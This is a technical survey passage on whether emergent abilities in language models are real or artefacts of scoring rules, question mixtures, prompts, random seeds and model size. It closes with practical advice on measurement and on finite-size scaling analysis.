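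Their first experiment used the four GPT-3 models then available from OpenAI, with 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match scores showed the familiar flat line and late rise. Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to get the right answer. These scores improved steadily with model size. Koyejo explained the reason for rescoring to Quanta Magazine (2024) by noting that 376 is a much better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34, but exact match gives both zero.

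They also returned to exact match with many more questions. Every model now scored above chance, and scores fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts. This is stronger evidence than the edit-distance curve because it keeps the original scoring rule and tests a specific consequence of the theory. The smooth edit-distance curve is based on only four points, with a 26-fold gap in model size between the last two, so it would not show a jump inside that gap.

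For their second test, Schaeffer and colleagues applied the breakthroughness formula to published BIG-bench results, covering every combination of task, scoring rule and model family. They found possible jumps under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred scoring rules. Exact match and the usual multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities in Jason Wei's hand-labelled list.

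The 92% would mean little if about 92% of BIG-bench tasks used those two rules in the first place. It is more useful to compare rules within a task, which is possible because BIG-bench often scores the same answers in several ways. When Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks where the LaMDA models showed a jump under the multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. For a question with two outcomes, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the right one. The survey also had some 88,000 curves to search, from about 220 tasks, 40 rules and 10 model families, and a few would probably look like jumps by chance.

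In the third test, they set out to create jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities:

- They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off, such as 0.003 or 0.004, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.
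- They trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single images rose gradually, but a rule that required every image in a short sequence to be right produced a jump.
- A convolutional network that read handwritten digits showed the same effect when it had to get every digit in a set right, in sets of up to ten.

The image experiments prove that a scoring rule can produce a jump without any sudden change in the models, but they do not show that it produced a particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that language models might still have emergent abilities. They could not rescore PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which were private at the time.

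### Extending the argument to greedy decoding

The formula e^(−loss) gives the chance of the right token when the model picks at random according to its probabilities. Many tests instead use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, or top-k sampling, which picks from the k most probable. Under greedy decoding, a right token with probability 0.28 always comes out if it ranks first and never does if it ranks third, even though the loss is the same in both cases.

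Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, therefore measured ranks. Their quantity RBP_k is the share of tokens in a text for which the right token is among the model's k most probable. Across 24 models from four families, with S standing for the number of parameters, they found that

−log RBP_k ∝ S^(−α)

The fit was close for k from 1 to 100 on most texts. It was poor for k of 20,000 and above, where almost every correct token is in the top k regardless of model size. With k = 1, which corresponds to greedy decoding, α ranged from about 0.05 to 0.13, similar to the exponents for the loss. If positions are independent, the chance of getting N consecutive tokens right is (RBP_k)^N. So a smooth law for single tokens can also produce a flat line followed by a late rise under greedy and top-k decoding.

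On a logarithmic axis, the formula from Yue and colleagues implies that a longer answer only moves the curve to the right, although they say it makes the rise sharper. At any answer length, −log of the success rate has to fall 22-fold for success to go from 10% to 90%. With an exponent of 0.134, the highest they measured for k = 1, this takes about ten billion times as many parameters. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition went from 8% to 80% with only 13 times as many parameters, which would need an exponent of about 0.93.

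Exact match can therefore explain where the addition curve bends, but not why it is so steep. For the curve to be that steep, the models' accuracy on the digits of sums must have improved far more quickly than their accuracy on ordinary text.

### Replies to the argument

Some replies accept the arithmetic but argue that the jump still matters. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit doesn't help test whether the model can add, and the amount of credit would be arbitrary. If the right answer is 1000, for example, edit distance rates 9000 as closer than 999, because 9000 is one edit away and 999 is four.

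Barak makes a similar point about reasoning, where one wrong step can make everything after it wrong. Real tasks often have many parts that must all succeed, so a steep curve correctly describes how useful the model is. This is compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' conclusion, because what a user can do with the models may change suddenly while the models themselves change gradually.

Barak also argues that the p^L formula may not help us predict performance on harder tasks. A sum clearly consists of digits, but we may not know the right parts of a harder task until someone has solved it, so we could apply the formula only afterwards. Wei likewise wrote that a smooth substitute that predicted exact match would be very significant, but that he had seen no substantial evidence of one. The HumanEval forecast by Hu and colleagues partly achieves such prediction, at low success rates. They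 warn against inferring accuracy directly from loss, since a loss of 1.0 does not correspond to any fixed accuracy until someone has measured the relation for that task.

A smooth score can also improve for reasons unrelated to the ability. Wei and colleagues measured loss on six BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped. On all six, loss was already falling among the models that scored near chance. But on the three multiple-choice tasks, it fell for the wrong options as well as the right ones, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities.

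Suppose a model picks one of two options at random and gives it a probability of 0.99. Its average loss on the right option is 2.31 and its Brier score is 0.49. A second model that always gives each option 0.5 does much better, with a loss of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.25, though neither model can tell the right option from the wrong one. This weakens the LaMDA rescoring by Schaeffer and colleagues, since a smooth fall in the Brier score could come partly from less extreme probabilities. In the data of Wei and colleagues, the probabilities of right and wrong options diverged only at the scale where accuracy rose, so a score based on the difference between them might well have still shown the jump.

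### Jumps that remain

Wei and colleagues also rescored three text-generation tasks with BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give partial credit for answers that resemble the right one, and the jumps still appeared at the same scale. This is weaker evidence against a scoring effect than it seems, because Schaeffer and colleagues showed that BLEU and one version of ROUGE can themselves rise sharply when a model improves gradually. BLEU multiplies its scores for matching runs of one, two, three and four words, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it has no four-word match.

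The loss curves are better evidence. Wei notes that the loss on transliteration from the phonetic alphabet has a large kink at the point where the usual score jumps, and exact-match scoring cannot have caused a kink in the loss.

Hu and colleagues found another pattern that greater resolution did not remove. They tested eight tasks that required a model to infer an unusual rule from examples in the prompt. The formula e^(−cN^(−α)), where N is model size, fitted their other tasks with a constant α. On five of the eight, success accelerated with size relative to this formula. They proved that when a task chains several steps, each with its own constant rate of improvement, progress instead slows relative to the formula as the hardest step becomes the limit. Multi-step scoring therefore cannot explain the acceleration. They suggest that two internal circuits can each solve the task and that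 the faster-improving one takes over in larger models. This fits the curves, but each task had only 20 questions, and they call their test of the idea superficial.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) uses no test questions. It tracks continuous statistics during training, including word length, vocabulary and the distance between probability distributions, and reports that several of them changed abruptly at the same time. This is evidence against a pass mark being the cause of the jump, though a sudden change in vocabulary is quite different from a sudden ability to do a task.

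A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of scoring rule explains some reported jumps but not all. As evidence, it cites sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) similarly reports tipping points when performance is plotted against pretraining loss. Rosie Zhao and colleagues also found that runs with different seeds can fall into separate clusters even under a continuous score.

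### Running the check

The investigator should save every answer and, where possible, the probabilities behind it, then choose a continuous score before looking at the curve. Zhao advises replacing exact match with a continuous score where possible, but the best replacement depends on the task:

| Task | Continuous score | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sums, spelling and other short answers | Share of correct digits or letters, and log-probability of the whole right answer | The same number can split into tokens in several ways |
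| Multiple choice | Log-probability of the right option minus that of the best wrong option | Averages can hide a few very confident errors |
| Code and other tasks with many right answers | Success rate over repeated samples | Needs an automatic checker and a lot of computing |
| Reasoning in several steps | Success at each step when the earlier steps are right | Someone has to know what the steps are |

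In the first row, counting digits is safer than counting tokens. Hu and colleagues note that GPT-4's vocabulary allows 123 to be encoded as one, two or three tokens, which changes L in the formula even though the answer looks the same.

The number of questions should depend on the smallest success rate that matters. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a test needs about 3 divided by the true rate, which is 3,000 questions for a rate of 0.001. With 2,000 questions, it would record no successes about 14% of the time. One success gives only a poor estimate of the rate. Getting the standard error down to 20% of the rate takes about 25 successes, or about 25,000 questions at a rate of 0.001.

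Repeated sampling can replace some of the extra questions when the model picks tokens at random. It doesn't help with greedy decoding, which gives the same answer every time. It also helps little with multiple choice, because a model that guesses is often right. With four options, a test needs about 7,500 questions before a score of 26% is two standard errors above the 25% expected from guessing.

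If the task has obvious parts, the next step is to raise the measured accuracy per part, p, to the power of L, the number of parts, and compare the result with the exact-match score. The two can differ greatly if, for example, a model gets half of all ten-digit answers completely right and every digit of the others wrong. Its digit accuracy is 0.5, so p^L is about 0.1%, but its exact-match score is 50%. In that case the errors are not independent and p^L does not explain the curve.

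A stronger test is to change L and predict where the rise will move. Exact match reaches 50% at p = 0.93 for ten parts and at p = 0.79 for three. Longer sums may have harder digits, so a cleaner method is to keep the same questions and count a group of answers as correct only if every answer in it is right, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with images. If the rise appears at the predicted model size for each group length, the scoring rule explains its position.

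If the continuous score rises steadily and correctly predicts exact match, the jump is not evidence of a sudden change inside the models. The larger models are still more reliable, and their rate of improvement still needs an explanation. A new mechanism could also have formed gradually over the same range.

If the continuous score also jumps between models of similar size, the pass mark does not fully explain the jump. The mixture of questions, the prompt or an unusual training run could also cause it, so this result alone does not establish a new mechanism.

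Sometimes the continuous score rises steadily but doesn't predict exact match. It may then be measuring something other than the ability, as with the model whose Brier score improved because it became less confident. The investigator should try a score closer to the task before calling the jump an artefact.

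## Checking the questions, the prompt and the random seed

A benchmark score is an average over questions, and an average can stay flat while its parts move in opposite directions. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and four models of increasing size get these shares right:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
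| Hard questions | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Whole test | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The second and third models improved on the hard questions but got worse on the easy ones, so the overall score doesn't seem to change until the fourth model.

Such subsets of a test are called slices. Zhilin Zhao writes the overall score as A_s = πA_s^easy + (1 − π)A_s^hard, where π is the share of easy questions. The plateau depends on π. If 20% of the questions were easy, the same four models would score 0.28, 0.34, 0.37 and 0.54, a rise from the start. If 80% were easy, they would score 0.52, 0.46, 0.43 and 0.66, a fall followed by a rise.

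Slicing explains the plateau in this example but not the jump. Between the third and fourth models, the easy score rises by 0.25 and the hard score by 0.15, and neither score rose as fast between earlier models.

### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found a pattern of this kind in real tests. They ran 56 open models on MMLU's 14,042 questions and on five BIG-bench tasks, including arithmetic and Persian question-answering. Their score for a question is −(1 − p)², where p is the right option's share of the total probability on all the options. They located the jump by eye, ranked the questions by the average score of the models below it, and split the ranking into groups of equal size.

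On hard questions, scores fell with scale and then rose. On easy questions, they rose, fell and then rose steadily. The two trends roughly cancelled out until scores on the easy questions began to improve again, at about the scale where overall performance began to rise sharply. The table above corresponds to the last part of this pattern, when the hard score is already rising and the easy score is still falling. One sentence in an appendix swaps the two patterns for two of the tasks, but the abstract, the main text and the sample questions all match the description here. Wu and Lo also used the pattern to build a forecasting method.

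Three Pythia models trained on the same data illustrate the easy case. When asked what people make from cacao seeds, the model with 70 million parameters gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.37, the 160-million-parameter model gave it 0.71, and the one-billion-parameter model gave it 0.32. Wu and Lo compare this rise and fall to double descent, in which a network's test error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows.

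For hard questions, they suggest that models first learn to solve a simpler, distracting task. One MMLU question asks in which direction heat "doesn't flow". Models below the jump gave an average probability of 0.18 to the right option and 0.29 to the one that would be right without the "doesn't". This only weakly supports the explanation, because the models also gave 0.29 to "cold to hot ever", which is wrong with or without the "doesn't".

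The sorting method could produce part of the pattern. Suppose ten small models guess at random on questions with four options, and we rank the questions by how many of the ten models got each one right. The models will average about 50% on the top tenth and 4% on the bottom tenth, although no question is easier than any other. An eleventh model that also guesses will average 25% on both groups, so the "hard" questions will seem to have become easier for it and the "easy" ones harder.

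This effect cannot explain why scores on easy questions rise past the threshold, since it pushes those scores down. It could explain some of the recovery on hard questions. Wu and Lo report that three tasks without a jump did not show the opposing trends, which suggests that the pattern is more than a side effect of sorting. But on such tasks models beat guessing early, so the ranking of questions probably reflects difficulty more than luck.

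The shape of the curve also depends on the scoring rule. When Wu and Lo scored plain accuracy, the hardest groups dropped to almost zero and stayed there, so there was no clear U. When they scored the right option's raw probability instead of its share of the probability across all the options, scores on arithmetic and Persian question-answering no longer fell over any range of scale.

An investigator can avoid the sorting problem by ranking the questions with one set of models and plotting the scores of another, or by grouping the questions by a property that doesn't depend on any model, such as the number of carries in a sum. In 2022, Wei and colleagues split MMLU by subject. The last increase in scale produced the largest jump in social science and the smallest in science, technology and mathematics, but the curves for all the subject groups had similar shapes, so splitting by subject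 did not remove the jump.

Each slice also needs enough questions. Dividing 2,000 questions into ten slices leaves 200 in each, with a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points. With ten curves, one may well have a striking bend by chance.

### Solved examples in the prompt

Wei and colleagues put solved examples in most of their prompts. A model that does well on such a prompt may have had the ability already, or it may have worked out the task from the examples. Sheng Lu and colleagues (2024) argued for the second reading in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?*

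In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Lu and colleagues tested four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. They wanted to separate the effect of examples in the prompt from that of instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good responses. Without examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on 20 of the tasks and showed no emergent abilities. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which mainly tests memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests knowledge of linguistic form. They concluded that the supposedly emergent reasoning abilities depend on in-context learning.

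This does not hold for every ability. The largest GPT-3 model, which had no instruction tuning, could do some addition without solved examples, though it did much better with them.

Instruction-tuned models are a harder case, because they often succeed without examples. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025), which defends the view of Lu and colleagues, summarises their answer, which is that instruction tuning may let a model use the same in-context learning machinery when the prompt contains only an instruction. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If success without examples also counts as in-context learning, no test score could count against the theory. It needs separate evidence, such as showing that a model uses the same internal components with and without examples.

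*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* suggests that the achievements of later models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, cast doubt on the result. But those models had extensive training after pretraining, so their success does not show what pretraining alone provides. A better test would be to give the same tasks, with and without examples, to recent base models, which have only been pretrained.

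*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* also describes an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025) that bears more directly on the theory. They continued training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Basque text, once with 20% English mixed in and once without. The two versions ended with almost the same loss on new Basque text, but the version with English gained eight points on multiple-choice tests between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other version's scores never rose that sharply.

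A likely reason for the gap in test scores is that the Basque-only version lost its in-context learning. On separate tasks that used symbols instead of words and gave the rule only through examples, it lost nearly all of this ability within 2,000 steps, while the version with English kept over 94%. The loss came well before the gap in test scores, as expected if the tests depended on in-context learning. However, the Basque-only version's parameters had also moved much further from their starting values, so it may have lost other abilities as well.

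Even if Lu and colleagues are right, there is still a jump to explain. They argue that in-context learning grows stronger with scale until it is strong enough for a particular task. This would usefully replace dozens of separate questions with one, but it would not explain why in-context learning improves or why it becomes sufficient for some tasks earlier than for others. In-context learning may also not be a single ability. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) tracked it through the Pythia models at many sizes and stages of training, and found that different aspects of it developed in different ways.

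Zhilin Zhao advises comparing prompts with no examples, prompts with examples and prompts with only an instruction. It is useful to add one more, with examples that have the same layout but come from a different task. For a base model, the results could point to different explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Succeeds with an instruction alone | The ability does not depend on examples |
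| Needs examples, but those from another task are enough | The model did not know what form the answer should take |
| Succeeds only with examples of the task itself | The model works out the task from the examples |

The whole comparison should cover every model size, because an ability may jump with examples and rise smoothly without them.

### Learning the multiple-choice format

On MMLU, the required answer is usually a letter. The model has to find the right option and then produce the letter next to it, a step called symbol binding. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) formalised the idea and found that some large models were much better at it than others.

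Cloze scoring is an alternative to asking the model for the letter of the correct option. The prompt contains only the question, and the tester computes the probability the model assigns to the text of each option as a continuation. A model that scores higher this way may be able to answer the questions but unable to handle the letter format. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) compares the two methods on 22 models.

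Suppose four models of increasing size would get 40, 45, 50 and 55% of the questions right under cloze scoring. The first two have not learned to match options to letters, so they guess and score 25% on the lettered test. The last two match them perfectly and score 50 and 55%. The jump from 25 to 50% is real, but it comes from the third model's ability to use the letters, not from faster growth in its knowledge of law or history.

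Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, designed a test that isolates this step. Each prompt states a fact, such as that corn is yellow, asks for the colour of corn, and lists four colours with letters. The answer is in the prompt, so the model needs no outside knowledge. All the models they tested could always produce the colour itself, but some could not reliably produce its letter, so their errors must have come from the format. Many others got all or nearly all of the colour questions right but were far from perfect on MMLU, so their difficulty lay in MMLU's questions.

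Wiegreffe and colleagues also moved the right answer through all four positions and tried three sets of labels: A/B/C/D, Q/Z/R/X and 1/2/3/4. A model that always picks A then scores 25%, however often A was right in the original test. They ran the colour test on versions of Olmo 7B, an open model, saved during training, and narrowed down when it learned the format.

A model can become competent in one question format much later in training than in another. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested one model's knowledge of a set of facts in several formats during training. The model became competent at completing sentences by step 70,000, at open questions by step 85,000 and at multiple choice by step 99,000, but at multiple-choice questions with a negation only by step 868,000. Someone who tested only with the negated questions would have concluded that the model learned these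 facts about 12 times later than someone who tested only with sentence completion.

### Hundreds of runs of the same model

Most scaling curves have one training run at each size. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025, revised February 2026) asked what such a curve would look like with many runs at each size, each using a different seed.

They trained small transformers on two tasks and tested them on longer problems than any in the training data. In the counting task, a model is given two numbers and must list every number from the first to the second. Training sequences had up to 30 numbers, and test sequences had 60. In the addition task, models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits had to add 40-digit numbers, writing the answer backwards using position markers. They trained models of each size with 250 seeds for counting and 200 for addition.

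At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, with some models handling the longer problems well and others failing almost completely. As the addition networks grew, the most common score jumped from low to high. But the share of runs that scored above 20% rose more gradually, as did the average score of those runs, apart from one jump between two and three layers.

A worked example shows how single runs can jump when the underlying chances do not. Suppose the chance that a run succeeds is 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 at four sizes, and that a successful run scores 80% while a failed one scores 0%. Averaged over many seeds, the scores are 8, 24, 56 and 72%. Someone who trains one model at each size will instead see some sequence of zeros and eighties:

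| Result of one run at each size | Probability |
|---|---|
| Jump between sizes 1 and 2 | 17% |
| Jump between sizes 2 and 3 | 40% |
| Jump between sizes 3 and 4 | 17% |
| A success followed by a failure at a larger size | 23% |
| All four succeed or all four fail | 4% |

Nearly three quarters of such series contain a single clean jump from 0 to 80%. Two laboratories using the same method could find the jump in different places without either making a mistake.

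Exact-match scoring did not create the clusters. For each test sequence, Rosie Zhao and colleagues also recorded the highest loss on any single token, then averaged these values over the test. This score changes continuously with the token losses, but the runs still formed two groups at sizes where accuracy was split, so rescoring alone would not have removed the jumps.

The smallest networks, however, never succeeded on the longer problems, whatever the seed. For addition, successful runs first appeared at three layers when the width was fixed, and at two attention heads per layer when the depth was fixed. For counting, networks with one layer failed at every width, although they were nearly perfect on sequences of the length they had trained on. Rosie Zhao and colleagues interpret the smallest size at which any run succeeded as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only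 at a larger size, so a single series of runs could easily place the minimum too high.

Chance differences between runs can even make the average score fall as models grow. When the networks for counting were made wider, the average score fell and then recovered because the chance of a successful run did the same, while the average among successful runs rose throughout. The U-shaped curves that Wu and Lo found for hard questions might have a similar origin, but one run per model is too few to tell.

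A third experiment used English grammar. To turn "the dog that is barking can swim" into a question, a speaker moves "can", the verb of the main clause, to the front. A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary verb and produces "is the dog that barking can swim". The training questions fitted both rules. Of 80 networks with six layers, most applied the right rule every time and some applied the crude one every time, depending on the random seed. Networks with three layers mostly scored around 70% and rarely followed either rule consistently.

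### Restarting only the top of a model

Training a large model from scratch hundreds of times is too expensive, so Rosie Zhao and colleagues took two finished models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers. They then trained all the parameters further on mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions. They report 80 restarts for each mixture in the main text and 20 for the larger model in an appendix.

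When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training mixture, most restarts of the smaller model scored close to 0% because they did not produce a valid option. At 10%, the restarts split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or above. At more than 20%, all of them scored around or above chance. The larger model consistently reached that level with 10%. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, where a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the losses formed a single cluster. The ordinary training loss did not show the split, because its values formed one smooth cluster.

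These results are strong evidence that learning the multiple-choice format can depend on luck, but weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning, since the lower group failed on format and few models in the upper group scored far above guessing. All the restarts also reused the same lower layers from one original training run, so this method can't detect whether chance early in pretraining affects what those layers contain.

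The method could also exaggerate the role of chance. Normal pretraining does not produce a trained network with random top layers, and a mixture with 10% exam questions is very different from ordinary web text. Rosie Zhao and colleagues also chose an amount of training too small to restore the models' original scores, because they expected runs to split into clusters near such a threshold. The experiment therefore shows that clusters can occur in a language model, but not how often they occur in full training runs.

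Full runs exist for smaller models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new versions of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, for a total of 50 runs including the originals. Accuracy at a given size was mostly consistent across runs. Only two runs stood out, both at the largest size, and their training loss had sudden spikes.

This does not contradict the results on counting and addition. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for outliers on four tasks where models of every size already scored above chance. On several harder tasks, all the models were guessing, so there was no transition for the seed to affect. Even when total scores were similar, agreement between seeds on individual questions was only moderate, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

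Averaging across models can also hide sudden jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a study by Sun and Wang (2025) of several thousand models from a public leaderboard, which found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. But if each family of models jumps at its own scale, a curve fitted through all of them will be smooth. The study is therefore good evidence against a universal threshold, but provides little evidence about whether jumps occur within a single family.

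### When there is only one run at each size

The usual error bar reflects only the limited number of questions, so it does not include variation between runs. In a fine-tuning experiment with a 1,000-question test, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) put the usual error bar at ±3.4 percentage points. Variation between runs that differed only in their seed was about twice as large.

A few extra seeds help, but they may all succeed or all fail even when the outcome varies by seed. If each run has a 30% chance of success, three runs will all have the same outcome 37% of the time. Even ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of about 25%. Three seeds per model size are often enough to catch a fluke, but estimating the success rate takes ten or more.

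Extra seeds take the least compute at the smallest model sizes. If eight sizes each use twice the compute of the one before, running ten seeds instead of one at each of the four smallest sizes adds only about 53% to the total compute. The extra runs might also reveal the minimum capacity needed for the task. If one run in ten succeeds at some size, ten runs have a 65% chance of including at least one success.

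Another option is to repeat only the end of training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model to the 90% point, then finished the run three times with different data. The three versions averaged 55.7%, 55.5% and 55.6% over ten tests, while their scores on one commonsense test ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. Each repeat takes a tenth of the compute of a full run. But the versions share everything learned before the split, so this check misses differences that arise earlier. A test of a sudden jump should therefore split the runs before the ability appears.

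An average score can be stable across random seeds even when the score for a single ability is not. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports mostly single runs but checks one configuration with three seeds. Across those seeds, the tested method improved the overall average by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so one seed alone could have given the wrong sign. Investigators should therefore measure seed variation on the same questions as the claimed jump.

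If training runs can't be repeated with different seeds, the next best choice is to add model sizes between the existing ones. Neighbouring sizes should have similar chances of success, so a model that fails when the next smaller and next larger ones succeed is a sign that luck matters. Public checkpoints such as those from *PolyPythias* can also show how much results on a test vary between seeds, at least for small models.

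Without these checks, the claim should cover only the runs themselves. If the chance of success is 0.5 at two neighbouring model sizes, one run of each will show the smaller model failing and the larger one succeeding a quarter of the time, even though the chance of success is the same for both.

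## Testing whether the change gets sharper as models grow

A jump that survives the checks on scoring, questions, prompts and seeds might still be only a steep curve. Physicists tell the two apart by checking whether the curve keeps getting steeper as the system grows. It steepens without limit if the system has a phase transition, while its steepness levels off if the system has a crossover. This method, called finite-size scaling, needs curves from several sizes of the same system, which few studies of language models have produced.

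### How smooth curves approach a step

In a finite system the curve is smooth. The ability observable is an average over questions and, ideally, over training runs. One run may switch from wrong to right on a question when the task condition λ is 0.48 and another when it is 0.53, so the average changes gradually. Average properties of a finite number of molecules are also smooth, because they come from a finite sum of smooth terms. *Transformer-Based Characterization of Criticality in Directed Percolation* (2026), which uses a transformer to study a physical model of spreading, therefore estimates the threshold at several system sizes and extrapolates to an infinite system.

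A step can appear only in the limit. Take the curve

A_s(λ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(λ − 0.5)√s))

At λ = 0.6, the score is 0.73 for s = 100 and 0.99995 for s = 10,000. At λ = 0.4, the scores for the same two values of s are 0.27 and 0.00005. At every fixed λ except 0.5, the score approaches 0 or 1 as s grows, which mathematicians call pointwise convergence.

The largest gap between the curve and the step stays at one half however large s is, though, so the curve does not converge uniformly. For example, at λ = 0.5 + 1/√s, a point that moves towards the threshold as s grows, the score is always 0.73. No sequence of continuous curves can converge uniformly to a step, because the limit would have to be continuous. Zhilin Zhao uses this failure of uniform convergence to identify the critical region, where even a large model can differ greatly from the ideal one.

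### The width of the transition

The standard assumption, or ansatz, is that one S-shaped curve F describes every size after a change of horizontal scale:

A_s(λ) = F((λ − λ_c)s^(1/ν)) + s^(−ω)G((λ − λ_c)s^(1/ν)) + smaller terms

Here λ_c is the threshold and ν determines how quickly the transition narrows. The term with G is a correction that matters in small systems and fades at a rate set by ω.

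If F is the logistic curve used above, it reaches 10% at −2.197 and 90% at +2.197, so the rise spans 4.39 units on the rescaled axis. Dividing by s^(1/ν) gives the width on the original axis, 4.39 × s^(−1/ν). With ν = 2, the width is 0.44 at s = 100 and 0.044 at s = 10,000.

Zhao uses ν in two incompatible ways. The ansatz implies a width proportional to s^(−1/ν), but the theorem Zhao proposes as a research target has a width proportional to s^(−ν). For ν = 2 and s = 100, the second formula gives a width of 0.00044, a thousand times smaller than the first gives. The two agree only when ν = 1, so a reported exponent is hard to interpret without its formula. All values of ν for widths below follow the first convention.

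### Measuring widths and collapsing curves

The investigator measures the full curve over λ at several sizes, using enough seeds to average over runs that split into clusters, and reads off the 10–90% width of each curve. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the widths should form a straight line with slope −1/ν. A crossover can look the same at first:

| Size s | Width if the curve sharpens without limit | Width if it levels off at 0.10 |
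|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 1,600 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 6,400 | 0.055 | 0.14 |

An error of 20% in each width could hide the difference at s = 400 but not at s = 6,400. The values of λ also have to get closer together as s grows, because a spacing of 0.05 puts about nine points inside the first transition and only one inside the last.

One can also check the ansatz before estimating ν. At λ = λ_c, the rescaled variable is zero at every model size, so all the curves should cross at the same point, apart from the corrections. If the crossings shift steadily as models grow, either the corrections are large or the sizes have no common threshold.

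The last step is to plot every score against (λ − λ_c)s^(1/ν) and see whether the curves fall onto one, which physicists call a data collapse. The shape of that single curve, F, isn't known in advance, so physicists need a measure of how well the curves agree. *Deep learning lattice gauge theories* (2024) describes the usual one, a quantity that is zero only for a perfect collapse. A computer adjusts the threshold and exponents to minimise it. A few noisy curves are easy to align this way, so a harder test is to fit the threshold and exponents to the smaller sizes and use them to predict the curve for the largest.

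Curves that line up after each is rescaled by its own midpoint are much weaker evidence. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested how many items models can count and divided each length by the length at which that model started to fail. The curves lined up, but this can happen without a transition. Suppose a model handles each item correctly with probability p, independently of the others, so that its score on L items is p^L. The fall from 80% to 20% then spans exactly twice the length at which the score is 50%, whatever p is. For p = 0.99, the score is 50% at 69 items and falls from 80% to 20% between 22 and 160. For p = 0.999, all three lengths are about ten times greater, so the two curves coincide after rescaling.

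*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) measured relative widths for 19 combinations of model and task. The rescaled curves fell within a common band, but their widths differed significantly. The study warns against treating this collapse as evidence of a universal law.

### Sharpness in the task and jumps in scale

Finite-size scaling describes how sharply the score changes with λ, but Wei and colleagues reported jumps as s increases. With a constant threshold, the ansatz does not produce graphs like theirs. In the logistic example with λ = 0.6, the score climbs slowly from 52% at s = 1 to 73% at s = 100 and 90% at s = 483, with no flat stretch near zero.

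A late jump along s requires a threshold that moves as models grow. Suppose the number of digits that a family of models can add rises by one for every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose also that accuracy falls from 90% to 10% over 0.44 digits, treating digits as a continuous quantity. Accuracy on three-digit sums will then rise from 10% to 90% within a 2.8-fold increase in compute. If the fall is spread over two digits instead, the same rise needs a 100-fold increase. The suddenness that Wei and colleagues saw therefore depends on both how wide the transition is and how fast the threshold moves.

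Zhao links the two axes by comparing each finite model with an ideal one that has unlimited data, unlimited size and perfect training. Let Δ(q) be the margin by which the ideal model exceeds the pass mark on a family of questions q. Zhao's margin criterion is that a finite model has the ability if

optimisation error + architecture error + sample error < Δ(q)

Optimisation error comes from stopping training before the loss reaches its minimum, architecture error from the limited size of the network, and sample error from limited data. Zhao defines them by writing ε(N, P, ∂ℓ) for the performance gap of a model with N training examples, P parameters and a remaining distance ∂ℓ from the best training loss:

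ε(N, P, ∂ℓ) − ε(∞, ∞, 0) = [ε(N, P, ∂ℓ) − ε(N, P, 0)] + [ε(N, P, 0) − ε(N, ∞, 0)] + [ε(N, ∞, 0) − ε(∞, ∞, 0)]

This equation is always true, because the intermediate terms cancel. It becomes informative only when someone can bound each bracket.

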